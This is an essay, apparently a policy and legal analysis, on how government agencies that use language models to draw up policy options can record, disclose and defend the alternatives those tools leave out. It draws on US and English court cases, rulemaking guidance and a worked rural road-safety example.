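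The dispute in Seven County was about the railway's effects, so the ruling left the duty to consider alternatives in place but probably made it easier to satisfy. An agency can still fail to satisfy it. ELR's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026) summarises a February 2026 ruling on an oil drilling project in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had eliminated two alternatives, developing the project more slowly and reducing its greenhouse gas emissions. A federal trial court in Washington held that the bureau should not have eliminated them without further analysis. The court cancelled the environmental review and the project's approval, and sent the matter back to the bureau.

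Other courts need not follow a trial court's ruling. The case also concerned alternatives that the bureau had identified and then dropped, so the environmental groups could cite them. If an AI system's filter dropped a lower speed limit, challengers could similarly cite a record of the long list, but that record would not show a limit that the search never found.

### The plan to write rules with Gemini

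The Department of Transportation, which lost the airbag case, is now planning to draft rules with a language model. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. According to someone who attended a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

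A proposed rule already reflects a choice among policies. In the demonstration, the software went from a topic to a proposal, and no one compared alternatives in between.

Staff also objected. One thought the presenter saw staff's future job as proofreading AI output, and another called the approach "wildly irresponsible". They told ProPublica that rulemaking takes expertise in the subject and the law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

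The department did not respond to ProPublica, so its position comes from notes of an internal meeting. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough" and said the department did not even need "a very good rule". In response to worries about false statements, the presenter said staff would catch them. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published, according to an employee briefed on the matter.

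New rulemaking procedures from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) took effect on 27 May. When the department proposes a "significant" rule, they require it to summarise the alternatives it considered, compare their costs and benefits, and explain why it did not pursue them. Significant rules include those likely to cost the economy $100 million a year. The preamble and the general procedures for writing rules do not mention artificial intelligence.

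This requirement would help if an official had rejected a lower speed limit, but it would do little if Gemini's options had never included one, because the department has to discuss only the alternatives it considered. Every proposal must also identify the material data, studies and models behind it. A challenger could argue that "models" includes a language model that supplied the options, but the word appears in a list of evidence, so the department probably meant economic and scientific models.

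The department may not be typical. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's use of AI lagged well behind its announcements, and that many of its tools did routine jobs such as scheduling. In August, the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that former federal officials had warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI.

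### Must an agency explain its prompts?

Such a challenge could rest on ordinary mistakes in a rule, which courts already know how to judge. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the American legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency must also justify how it used the model.

Ascher and Lewis start from cases about mathematical models. When an agency bases a rule on a model of, say, air pollution, courts expect it to explain the model's assumptions and methods, defend any part that a challenger disputes, and show that it understands the model's limits. They reason that an agency using a language model must likewise explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. Simply approving the output of a tool known to make mistakes would be arbitrary.

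Ascher and Lewis also argue that people in the agency must do some of the thinking. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency make a rule only after considering the relevant material, and the reasons it publishes are supposed to come from that consideration. A leaked proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal regulations. Ascher and Lewis doubt that 12 minutes would be enough. They make a similar point about public comments, citing a court's warning that officials may breach their duty if they depend on "severely skewed" staff summaries.

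The comparison with mathematical models fits some uses of AI better than others. If a language model estimates how many deaths speed cameras would prevent and the ministry relies on the number, the ministry should have to defend the method. If the model only suggests cameras, and engineers work out the effects, the ministry can defend cameras without mentioning the model, since agencies do not normally have to explain how a member of staff thought of an idea.

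The case is harder when a ministry relies on the model to conclude that no other measure deserves study. The engineers' work on cameras does not support that conclusion, so the ministry would need another basis for it. Ascher and Lewis's argument seems strongest here, because the search method is the only evidence that the list is adequate.

Ascher and Lewis also suggest that a model prompted to support a conclusion may be unable to abandon it, and that this could breach the rule against officials irrevocably prejudging an issue. They know of no challenger who has met that standard. The model also does not make the legal decision, and an official who is open to persuasion can prompt it again.

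Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how it would apply when people do substantial work on a rule. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) describes the arguments against merely approving a model's output as "reasonable—albeit untested".

### Treating the model as a junior colleague

Ascher has also proposed working rules for agencies, without claiming that courts could enforce them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), written for the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, compares a language model to a diligent junior employee whose work a manager must check. He thinks a model can usefully review research, set out competing views and criticize a draft proposal.

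Several of his principles would have improved the transport minister's list. He says officials should avoid prompts that contain the conclusion they want and ask the model for counterarguments. They should consider asking the same question more than once, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. Anyone who reviews an output should see the prompts behind it. Under that rule, a manager would have noticed an instruction to avoid longer journeys.

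His most demanding principle is that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take about as much work as doing the task themselves. He gives the example of a lawyer who can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision but would struggle to check a claim that the rule fits every relevant decision. A list of policy options raises the same difficulty, because checking it for omissions means repeating the search. By this principle, a ministry could use a model to add measures to its own list but should not treat the model's list as complete.

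Ascher also wants agencies to produce no more AI-generated text than their staff have time to review. Under the transport department's procedures, reviewing offices should comment on a draft rule within seven days. They might manage that now but be overwhelmed if each draft took only 20 minutes to write.

The Harvard essay covers good practice, while the article with Lewis makes claims about existing law. An agency could therefore ignore most of the essay's advice and still win in court if its published reasons were sound, or follow the advice carefully and lose because it had not answered an important comment.

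### "It was ChatGPT"

A court dealt with an AI-assisted decision in May 2026, though the case concerned grants and not a rule. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and culture. They asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE then cancelled more than 1,400 grants based on the answers. One of these was to a whaling museum, and the model had flagged it because the museum wanted to be inclusive.

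The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. The court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT", and rejected the argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion, and then adopted the model's classifications and reasons. The court held that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment.

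It did not decide whether an agency must explain its prompts or search for more alternatives. The prompt also stated the unlawful criterion openly, which made DOGE's responsibility easy to establish. A ministry that asked a neutral question and got an incomplete list would have a better defence against a charge of bad motives, but it would still find it hard to disclaim responsibility for the list after adopting it.

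### The missing speed limit in court

Suppose the road ministry were a US federal agency that set rural speed limits (in reality the states set them), and it adopted speed cameras through a formal rule. A challenger would first have to show that the rule caused a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Courts reject grievances that the whole public shares, so being a worried driver might not be enough. A road-safety charity could sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them, perhaps someone living beside a dangerous road, could have sued alone.

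If the charity got that far, the result would depend heavily on what the ministry knew. The table gives predictions based on the cases above.

| What happened | Likely result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charity proposed a lower limit during public comments, and the ministry ignored it | Probably unlawful | Agencies must address significant comments |
| The ministry had earlier found that lower limits save lives, but did not discuss them | Probably unlawful | This is close to State Farm |
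| Nobody raised a lower limit, and the ministry had never studied one | Uncertain | The option is obvious, but agencies need not consider every policy |
| The ministry considered a lower limit and cited evidence that drivers would ignore it | Probably lawful | Judges should not replace a reasonable choice with their own |
| The missing measure was an obscure road marking that nobody had raised | Probably lawful | Courts do not expect agencies to think of everything |

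The third row is the closest to the original example. The charity would argue that speed is an important aspect of any problem involving road deaths and that no competent agency could overlook it. The ministry would reply that the airbag case involved an option already within an existing rule, while a new speed limit is a separate policy. It could add that the charity had the chance to suggest one and did not. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

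These predictions change little if a model caused the omission. The judge would look at what the ministry considered and the reasons it gave, not at whether a person or a model dropped the alternative. The ruling on the humanities grants suggests that blaming the model would be a poor defence.

The model's role could still affect the evidence. An official who crossed out the lower limit might have left a note of his reasons. If a model left it out, the ministry could not replace the missing note by having the model generate reasons once the case had begun, because courts do not accept justifications that an agency produces afterwards. A saved prompt could help the ministry by showing that it had asked an open question, or hurt it by showing that the official had excluded longer journeys without saying why.

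Even a successful challenge might not produce a lower limit. Courts can overlook errors that made no difference, so the ministry might argue that it would have chosen the same measure anyway. On the scores used earlier, that argument would fail if lives saved carried half the weight, because the lower limit scores 7.0 and cameras score 6.5. If the court cancelled the rule, rural roads would lose their cameras, which the charity might not want. The judge could instead leave the cameras in place while the ministry reconsidered. The ministry could then study the lower limit and choose cameras again, much as the department stayed with a choice of restraints in 1984.

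A charity could bring this challenge without knowing that the ministry had used AI, because the published rule would show that a lower limit was missing. To use Ascher and Lewis's argument, however, a challenger would have to know that the agency had written prompts. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that federal agencies are already using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, and that AI-generated text can go undetected. Courts also usually presume that officials have done their jobs properly, so they would rarely make an agency hand over its prompts on a suspicion that a chatbot wrote the options.

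## Recording the options and disclosing the search

A court or parliamentary committee can examine the transport ministry's prompts only if somebody kept them. The ministry could keep them in an options record, a document that also shows which options the search found and, for each one dropped, who or what removed it and why. Britain and the European Union already expect officials to write down part of this when people draw up the list.

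### Long lists and short lists

*The Green Book (2026)* is the UK government's guidance on comparing ways to meet an objective. Departments must follow it for significant spending and should also use it for regulations. Officials first draw up a long list of options, partly to avoid overlooking a better one, and then cut it to about five. They should explain which options they considered and why they kept or dropped each one.

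The guidance recommends splitting a proposal into five choices: how much to cover, what solution to use, who delivers it, how fast, and who pays. Officials and outside experts meet in workshops to rate the possibilities for each choice green (the best), amber (acceptable) or red (rejected). They must explain every rating in a brief paragraph, with its evidence and assumptions. The guidance's sample table, for a programme of roads between five cities, shows that the planners dropped tolls and a link to the fifth city, information of a kind missing from the transport minister's list.

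Every new solution in the sample table is a refurbished or newly built highway, though, so somebody had settled on roads before the table began. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) acknowledges that business cases typically address how best to carry out a project, not which project would be right for an area. For example, a business case for a speed camera programme could record every rejected camera without mentioning a speed limit as an alternative.

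The Green Book also recommends against simple weighting and scoring, which it says lacks an objective basis. The minister's list was produced this way, using a weighted sum. The Green Book accepts a more careful version in which experts and stakeholders set the weights by comparing swings from the worst score on the list to the best. In the road case, they would ask whether raising lives saved from 2 to 8 matters more than raising public acceptance from 3 to 9. Somebody has to answer that question, though others may disagree with the answer.

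For new regulations, the UK government's *Template for options assessment* has officials explain why they discarded options and how they chose their preferred option from the short list. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2020) warns in guidance it updated in 2025 that an inappropriate range of options is highly likely to make an assessment unfit for purpose. So a reviewer can already object that a list is too narrow.

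The EU has a similar rule. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, calls assessing the impacts of a range of policy options a key part of how the European Commission should prepare its proposals. The Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) makes the impacts of the different options one of two fundamental questions for every impact assessment.

In April 2026, the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) set minimum requirements for exceptionally urgent proposals that go ahead without the usual impact assessment. Officials must publish an analysis within three months of adoption. It must cover at least the problem, the approach the Commission chose and that approach's main impacts, but it need not cover alternatives. The Commission promises to document every such exemption and to produce more impact assessments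 overall. EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), from a network of environmental groups, objects that the criteria for urgency are loose and that documenting an exemption afterwards does not address this. The Commission was still revising its detailed guidelines in August.

### Counting what drops out

None of these procedures was meant for software that reads thousands of documents and keeps a few. Medical researchers have more experience with this kind of selection. Matthew Page and colleagues published the current version of their reporting standard for systematic reviews, *The PRISMA 2020 Statement*, in 2021.

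The best-known part is a flow diagram, which starts with the number of records that each database returned. It then gives the number of duplicates, the number that reviewers excluded after reading the title and abstract, the number of full reports they could not obtain, and the number they read and rejected, with reasons. Reviewers who used automation tools should report exclusions by software and by people separately. A checklist also includes the full search strategy for every database, with any limits, and the date of each search, so another team can repeat the search and see whether it gets the same result.

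Counts are enough for 5,000 abstracts, because a list of 5,000 reasons would be too long to read. A long list of policy measures might have 20 entries, so the record can name each measure that was dropped and explain why. The diagram also has no box for studies that the search never found. Publishing the search strategy addresses this, because readers can then spot a badly worded search.

### A record for the rural roads

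Suppose the transport ministry had kept a record, and that the speed limit was missing from the list because of the official's wording. The record might look like this.

| Entry | What the ministry wrote |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | Cut deaths on rural roads (minister's words) |
| Request | "List measures to cut deaths on rural roads without lengthening journeys." One official wrote it and ran it once, on 3 March |
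| Tool and model | Supplier's options tool, version 4.2, with the January release of its language model and default settings |
| Sources | Two research databases, searched 3 March, for studies since 2015 that count deaths |
| Long list | 20 measures (names attached) |
| Exclusions | Tool merged 9 into other measures. Tool's filter removed 5 that scored below 3 for public acceptance. Official removed 2 as unaffordable |
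| Weights | Lives saved 0.5, cost 0.25, public acceptance 0.25 (supplier's defaults) |
| Human changes | Official corrected two figures about cameras and resurfacing |
| Check for missing options | None |
| Choice | Minister chose speed cameras on 12 March, for reasons attached |

The record fits on one page. An outsider can see from it that the official added the condition about journey times, which the minister had not mentioned, and that nobody in government chose the weights. Nobody looked for missing measures, and the empty row where that check belongs is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph. If the supplier still runs the same version of the model, the outsider can delete "without lengthening journeys", repeat the request and see whether a lower limit appears. A good reason to save the long list is that it will be the only evidence left if the supplier has retired that version.

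Anyone can check why the filter removed the five measures, because it used a fixed rule that compared each score with 3. A chatbot's explanation of why it never mentioned a measure deserves less weight. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models apply rules, points out that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The ministry should mark such an explanation as the model's own account, or record the reason as "unknown".

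A record also needs to cover the documents behind the long list. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes a log of what a search tool left out, which he calls "negative provenance". It would separate the documents that reached the model from those the tool retrieved but ranked too low, and from passages it cut for length. Each exclusion would carry a standard code, such as "redundant" or "too old", along with the scores and thresholds that applied. An auditor could then look for patterns, such as a tool retrieving twelve studies of lower speed limits and excluding every one as too old. Niu has not tested the idea on officials, and the log can contain only what the tool retrieved.

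Somebody might alter the record after a fatal crash, so any change should be detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own and approve them. One common way to make a file tamper-evident is to give each entry a short code that software computes from the entry and the previous code. If the ministry had already sent the latest code to the audit office, it could not alter the request of 3 March unnoticed, because the change would alter every later code. The auditor would not need to see the advice itself when receiving the code.

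### How many options are missing?

The empty row in the table is the hardest one to fill in, since nobody can list what nobody has thought of. It is sometimes possible to estimate how many such options there are. Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Spoor and colleagues tried the same method on literature searches in the *BMJ* in 1996. The estimate is

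N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose the model lists 20 road measures, a team of engineers and police officers lists 15 without seeing the model's list, and 10 measures are on both. Then N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30. The model found 10 of the team's 15 measures, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the measures there are, its 20 measures are two thirds of the total, so the total is 30. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different measures, so about five are still missing.

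This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of zero to about eleven missing measures. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same measure. If two of the ten matches are treated as different measures (say, average-speed cameras and fixed cameras), m falls to 8 and N rises to 37.5. The lists then contain 27 different measures, and about ten are missing instead of five. The merging rules used to produce the long list can therefore also distort the test of its completeness.

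The method also assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a measure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two similar language models would badly violate this assumption. Suppose that 30 measures exist and that each model lists 20, of which 18 are the same. The formula gives (20 × 20) / 18, or about 22. The lists contain 22 different measures between them, so the search looks complete when eight measures are missing. Models trained on much the same text tend to find and miss the same options, and this overlap lowers the estimate of how many remain to be found.

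People and models overlap too much as well, though probably less. Everybody thinks of cameras, and hardly anybody thinks of an obscure road marking, so the obvious measures turn up on both lists and push the estimate down. It is safer to read the result as a minimum. (The error can go the other way. If the team had seen the model's list and tried not to repeat it, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.)

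The estimate of five doesn't identify the missing measures or show whether any of them is worth having, but it may help an official decide whether to keep looking. The team's list of 15 measures is more useful than the estimate because it includes five that the model missed, one of which would very likely be a lower speed limit.

### Looking for options that are different

A long list can be nearly complete and still lead to a short list of four similar measures. Engineers who plan water supplies and power grids had this problem with optimisation models, which search for the single best plan and discard the rest. E. Downey Brill, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins proposed an alternative in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), arguing that public decisions always involve aims that the model leaves out. A plan that scores slightly worse in the model could therefore be much better once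 people take those aims into account.

Their method first finds the best plan. It then looks for a plan that performs nearly as well but uses as little as possible of whatever the first plan used:

minimise Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to f(x) ≥ (1 − s) × f*

Here xₖ is the amount of measure k, K is the set of measures in the first plan, f(x) is how well plan x performs, f* is the best performance possible, and s is the loss in performance the planners will accept. They can repeat the search, each time adding the measures from the latest plan to K.

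Suppose the transport ministry has £60 million. Cameras and safer junctions each save five lives for every £10 million, and the ministry can spend up to £30 million on each. Lower speed limits, with the signs and policing they need, save 4.5 lives for every £10 million, up to £40 million. The best plan puts £30 million into cameras and £30 million into junctions, saving 30 lives and spending nothing on lower limits.

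Now suppose the ministry will accept any plan that saves at least 28 lives. The method looks for the one that spends least on cameras and junctions. That plan puts £40 million into lower limits, which saves 18 lives, and the remaining £20 million into cameras, which saves ten. Lower limits go from nothing to two thirds of the budget, and the plan saves two fewer lives. A minister might well refuse to accept that loss, but the estimates could easily be wrong by more than two lives, and she may want slower traffic for reasons that aren't in the model, such as noise in villages.

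Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied this approach to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2021). They found that letting the total cost rise just 0.5% above the minimum allowed a wide range of investments. To stay within 10% of the minimum, the system needed either onshore or offshore wind, along with some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement. These findings are more useful to a minister than a single cheapest plan because they show which investments she has room to negotiate over.

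The method selects only from measures that somebody has put into the model, such as the lower limits in the second plan. An official can imitate it with a chatbot by asking for measures that work in a completely different way from those already on the list, and this may well produce something new. But the chatbot doesn't calculate how well each measure performs, so nobody can be sure that its suggestions are nearly as good as the measures on the list, or as different from them as possible.

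### What governments disclose now

Britain has an official register of algorithms, which departments fill in under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, says the standard sets out what information departments must share about the algorithms they have deployed. She chairs the panel, which advises the government's digital service, and says the panel can't give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly.

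The standard covers tools that significantly influence a decision with a public effect, and tools that deal directly with the public. On a natural reading, a purpose-built options tool that shapes road safety policy belongs in the first group. It is less clear whether a general chatbot that an official consults for ideas does too, because the department can argue that its staff made the decision and that the chatbot had only a slight influence. Departments have also been slow to publish records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records in January 2025.

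An outsider would learn little about the minister's list even from a perfect entry. Each record describes a tool's purpose, its supplier and how people oversee it, but not the request that an official typed on 3 March or the 16 measures that dropped out.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had used in his official role, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. His department had refused a request for his entire history, partly because it included personal use, but granted a narrower one. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. He had also asked for definitions of terms like "antimatter" and "digital inclusion". The department said his use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he got from officials.

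This was more than AlgorithmWatch got from the German ministry, and it shows that a department can release prompts without obvious harm. The question about small businesses is the most interesting because ChatGPT replied with a list of possible causes, and a minister's idea of the cause affects which remedies he considers. But the prompts weren't linked to any decision, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the list influenced a policy or Kyle read it and forgot about it. An options record would make that link, and wouldn't depend on a journalist thinking to ask.

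### Building the record into the tool

Officials in a hurry will not fill in ten rows by hand, so it makes sense for the software to fill in most of them. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) built a system that does something like this. It answers questions about whether an organisation's policies, meaning its rules on matters such as who may see personal data, allow something.

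Each set of rules comes in a ten-part package that specifies, among other things, the package's version, which documents the model may search, what evidence an answer needs, when a person must review the answer, what happens if evidence is missing, and which details the log must contain. The log holds the evidence, versions and times so that someone can reconstruct an answer even after the rules have changed.

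The researchers tested 13 methods on 600 tasks, using the same small language model for every method that needed one. The version with full auditing filled in every log field their design called for. Ordinary systems that search documents filled in about 81% of the fields, and models that answered without searching filled in 62.5%. The researchers chose the fields themselves, so the perfect score mostly shows that the system works as designed.

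The audited version chose the right answer in only 53.8% of the tasks. There were three possible answers, and always choosing "needs review" would have scored 45%, since it was correct in 272 of the 600 tasks. The rules were also short, partly invented examples, and a single expert wrote the reference answers. None of the tasks asked for alternatives, so the experiment can't show how well such a log would capture a search for policy options. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report the completeness of the log separately from the quality of the decisions, and a ministry should do the same, because a minister could receive a complete record of a search that produced poor options.

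### Advice that ministers want to keep private

Officials need to be able to suggest unpopular measures without immediate publicity. If every long list became public right away, they might stop writing down the embarrassing options. This is a serious objection to publishing a record before the decision, but a much weaker objection to keeping one.

The objection also applies less to a machine's suggestions than to a person's, because publishing its long list will not make a language model timid. The official's request is more sensitive, since it may reveal what the minister is considering, and the official's removal of two measures as unaffordable reflects his own advice. A ministry could release the long list and the filter rules as soon as it announced the decision, and withhold the rest for longer.

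British law already makes some distinctions of this kind. Departments may withhold information about policy while they are forming it, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Once the government has decided, that exemption no longer covers the statistical information behind the decision. The scores for the four road measures might count as statistical information, though a department could dispute that. Parliament or the audit office could also see the full record in confidence, and anyone who later challenged the decision would at least know that the record existed.

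Suppliers have a different reason for secrecy, since they may regard their prompts, merging rules and ranking methods as trade secrets. Some of these probably are worth protecting. Niu thinks an auditor doesn't need access to the inner workings of a commercial model. The log can give just a code and a few details for each excluded document, which would be enough to show whether the tool keeps dropping the same kind of evidence.

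The weights, however, are a political choice even when they are a supplier's defaults, and it is hard to see why they should be a trade secret. The ministry can avoid this dispute by setting the weights itself or by refusing to buy a tool whose weights are hidden.

### Paperwork that defends a choice

A more cynical objection is that officials will decide on cameras first and then write a record to match. OECD's *Identifying challenges and exploring solutions* warns that options assessment can become a "check-box" exercise, and the Green Book says that officials are often tempted to skip the long list and go straight to detailed costs.

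Following the guidance is not much of a safeguard. The five options on a typical British short list are carrying on as before, the minimum that would meet the objectives, a preferred scheme, and a more ambitious and a less ambitious version of that scheme. In the road case, the last three could be camera programmes of different sizes. Officials may add other kinds of measure, but they don't have to. The preferred scheme also sits between a larger and a smaller one, and Simonson and Tversky found that people tend to choose the middle option.

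A log that software writes during the search is harder to slant than a document that somebody writes afterwards. It would show that the request was submitted on 3 March, before the minister had chosen anything. An official who wants cameras could still run the request thirty times and keep the list that puts them first, so the log should count every attempt. He could also experiment on his own phone and then type the request that produced the list he wanted into the official tool. No log will catch that, but a second list from an independent team might, because the team would not know which answer he wanted.

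The record may have some value even when the official has already made the choice. An official who has to write "none" beside "check for missing options" may decide it is easier to spend an hour checking. A ministry could test this by giving the form to half of its teams and comparing the two groups' lists of options.

### Whether disclosure costs trust

Ministers may also worry that admitting they used AI will make people trust them less. There is good evidence for this outside government. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as a professor who used AI for grading. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who said nothing about it.

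A minister might naturally conclude that she should keep quiet, and she may look better in the public record if she does. Niu compared ten countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country's government put more of its services online, it became less likely to have any AI failure listed in a public database of incidents. The sample is small, and Niu accepts that the data can't show whether those governments had fewer failures or whether fewer of them came to light. A minister who publishes her options record makes any failures easier to find, so she benefits less from that uncertainty.

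But Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed the use of AI. A minister can't count on secrecy, because a journalist can request her prompts, an official can leak them, and a committee can ask her directly. If her use of AI is likely to come out anyway, she will probably do better to publish the record herself, preferably with the row for missing options filled in.

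## Challenging a decision and the options behind it

Suppose the transport ministry publishes its options record and a road-safety group reads it. The group could object to the minister's choice of cameras, to the ranking that put them first, to the weights used in the ranking, or to the absence of a lower speed limit from the options. Contestability is the practical ability to make such objections and get an answer. The table is written for an English ministry.

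| Object of the challenge | Who can raise it | Where | What they need to see | What they might get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The decision | Any MP, or a group with enough interest in the matter | Parliament, or a court if the decision may be unlawful | The decision and its reasons | A defence, a change of mind, or a court order cancelling the decision |
| The ranking | Engineers, auditors, people replying to a consultation | The ministry beforehand, an auditor or committee afterwards | The scores, in a form they can recalculate | Corrected scores and a new order |
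| The weights | Voters, MPs, affected groups | Mainly parliament | The weights and who set them | Weights that the minister chooses and defends |
| The absence of an option | Anyone who knows of the option | The ministry during a consultation, occasionally a court | The short list, and preferably the long list | A score for the option, or a fresh decision |

English courts hear challenges from anyone with a "sufficient interest", which a road-safety charity would usually have. Unlike in the United States, it would not need to find a member with a concrete injury. It would normally have to sue within three months. In court it could argue only that the minister had acted unlawfully, so it would have to take any objection that cameras are a poor choice to parliament.

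### Errors in the scores and disputes about the weights

Cameras scored 6.5 and junction redesign 6.25, so a small mistake could change the result. If cameras deserved 2 out of 10 for public acceptance instead of 3, the two measures would tie. Someone challenging the decision could not make this argument from a briefing that gave only the order of the options.

The drug company Eisai won the right to check a calculation of this kind in a 2008 Court of Appeal ruling, summarised by the British legal charity Legal Action Group. NICE, which advises the health service on which drugs are worth their cost, had given the company a read-only computer model of its drug's cost-effectiveness. The court held that fairness required a version Eisai could run with different inputs and assumptions, despite the extra time and cost.

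The minister's table would fit in a small spreadsheet, so a ministry could easily release a working copy. A road-safety group would have a weaker legal claim to that copy than Eisai had, because Eisai's own product was at stake. If a chatbot ranked the measures without calculating anything, the ministry would have no calculations to release.

People can object to the weights without finding a mistake. If lives saved count for twice as much as cost, junction redesign overtakes cameras once public acceptance carries more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the total weight. The supplier's defaults gave public acceptance 25%. An MP could ask the minister why 25% is better than 30%, and she would struggle to answer, but a judge would be reluctant to ask the same question. In the High Court's *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited) v Secretary of State* (2021), Mr Justice Holgate explained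 that political, social and economic choices about a road scheme were for the minister.

### A longer tunnel at Stonehenge

The Stonehenge campaigners nevertheless won, partly because the minister had not compared the alternatives. The scheme included a 3.3 km tunnel past the stones and a kilometre-long open cutting within the World Heritage Site. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee wanted a tunnel of about 4.5 km that ended outside the site. The longer tunnel would have cost £578 million more than the approved scheme, and covering the cutting would have cost £264 million more. The High Court held that the minister had a legal duty to consider the relative merits of these alternatives and cancelled his approval.

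The campaigners had advantages that the road-safety group lacks. The inspectors who examined the scheme had received evidence about the longer tunnel, and an international convention protects the site. English courts seldom require a minister to consider alternatives in planning cases unless the circumstances are exceptional. The campaigners' win also did not lead to a longer tunnel. The government approved the scheme again in 2023, and a new government dropped it in 2024 to save money.

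### Moseley v Haringey

The leading English case on telling the public about rejected options is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government used to repay councils in full for the relief they gave poorer residents on council tax, a local property tax. For 2013 it cut the repayment to 90% of the previous year's sum and told each council to design its own relief scheme and consult on a draft. Haringey proposed to cut relief by between 18% and 22% for all claimants except pensioners, and asked residents how to share out the cut.

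The consultation document did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses referred to other ways of filling the funding gap. All five justices held that the consultation was unlawful.

Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56* reproduces the justices' two lines of reasoning. Lord Wilson relied on a general duty of fairness. A public body that consults must do so while its proposals are still forming, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the replies into account. He added that it must sometimes also consult on "arguable yet discarded alternative options". He cited a ruling that the government had acted unlawfully by consulting on airport expansion in south-east England without including Gatwick.

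Lord Reed relied on the purpose of the statute, which was to let residents take part in the decision. To do that, they needed an outline of the realistic alternatives and the main reasons for the council's choice, but not a detailed discussion of each alternative. He also warned against long and complicated documents.

The UK Supreme Court's Haringey ruling has limits. Lord Reed noted that there is no general duty to consult before adopting a measure, so the duty has to come from a source such as a statute, a promise or an established practice. The court also declined to make Haringey consult again because that would have been disproportionate.

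Later judges have read *Moseley* narrowly. In 2015 a claimant argued that Trafford council should have asked residents about raising council tax or spending reserves. According to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, the judge pointed out that Lord Wilson had said only that fairness "sometimes" requires consultation on discarded options. O'Loughlin (2025), in *Moseley, Consultations, and the Age of Austerity*, finds that courts have limited this duty, though they have become more willing to examine the design and content of consultation documents.

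### A machine's discarded long list

The ministry's record names 16 measures that never reached the short list of four. If the ministry had to consult the public on those four, it probably would not have to describe the other 16, because Lord Reed wanted a short document and an annex listing all 20 would not help many drivers.

The two measures that an official removed as unaffordable are the simplest to explain, because the document could give his reason in a sentence. The five that the filter removed for low public acceptance should count as discarded too. The ministry chose to use the tool, and it would be odd to count a measure as discarded only if an official removed it himself. The explanation would be awkward, though, because the ministry would have to tell the public that it dropped five measures because it expected people to dislike them, when a consultation is a good way to find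 out whether they do.

The tool merged the other nine into broader measures, which could mislead people more. A document that lists "speed enforcement" but describes only cameras would appear to cover the subject while leaving out the lower speed limit.

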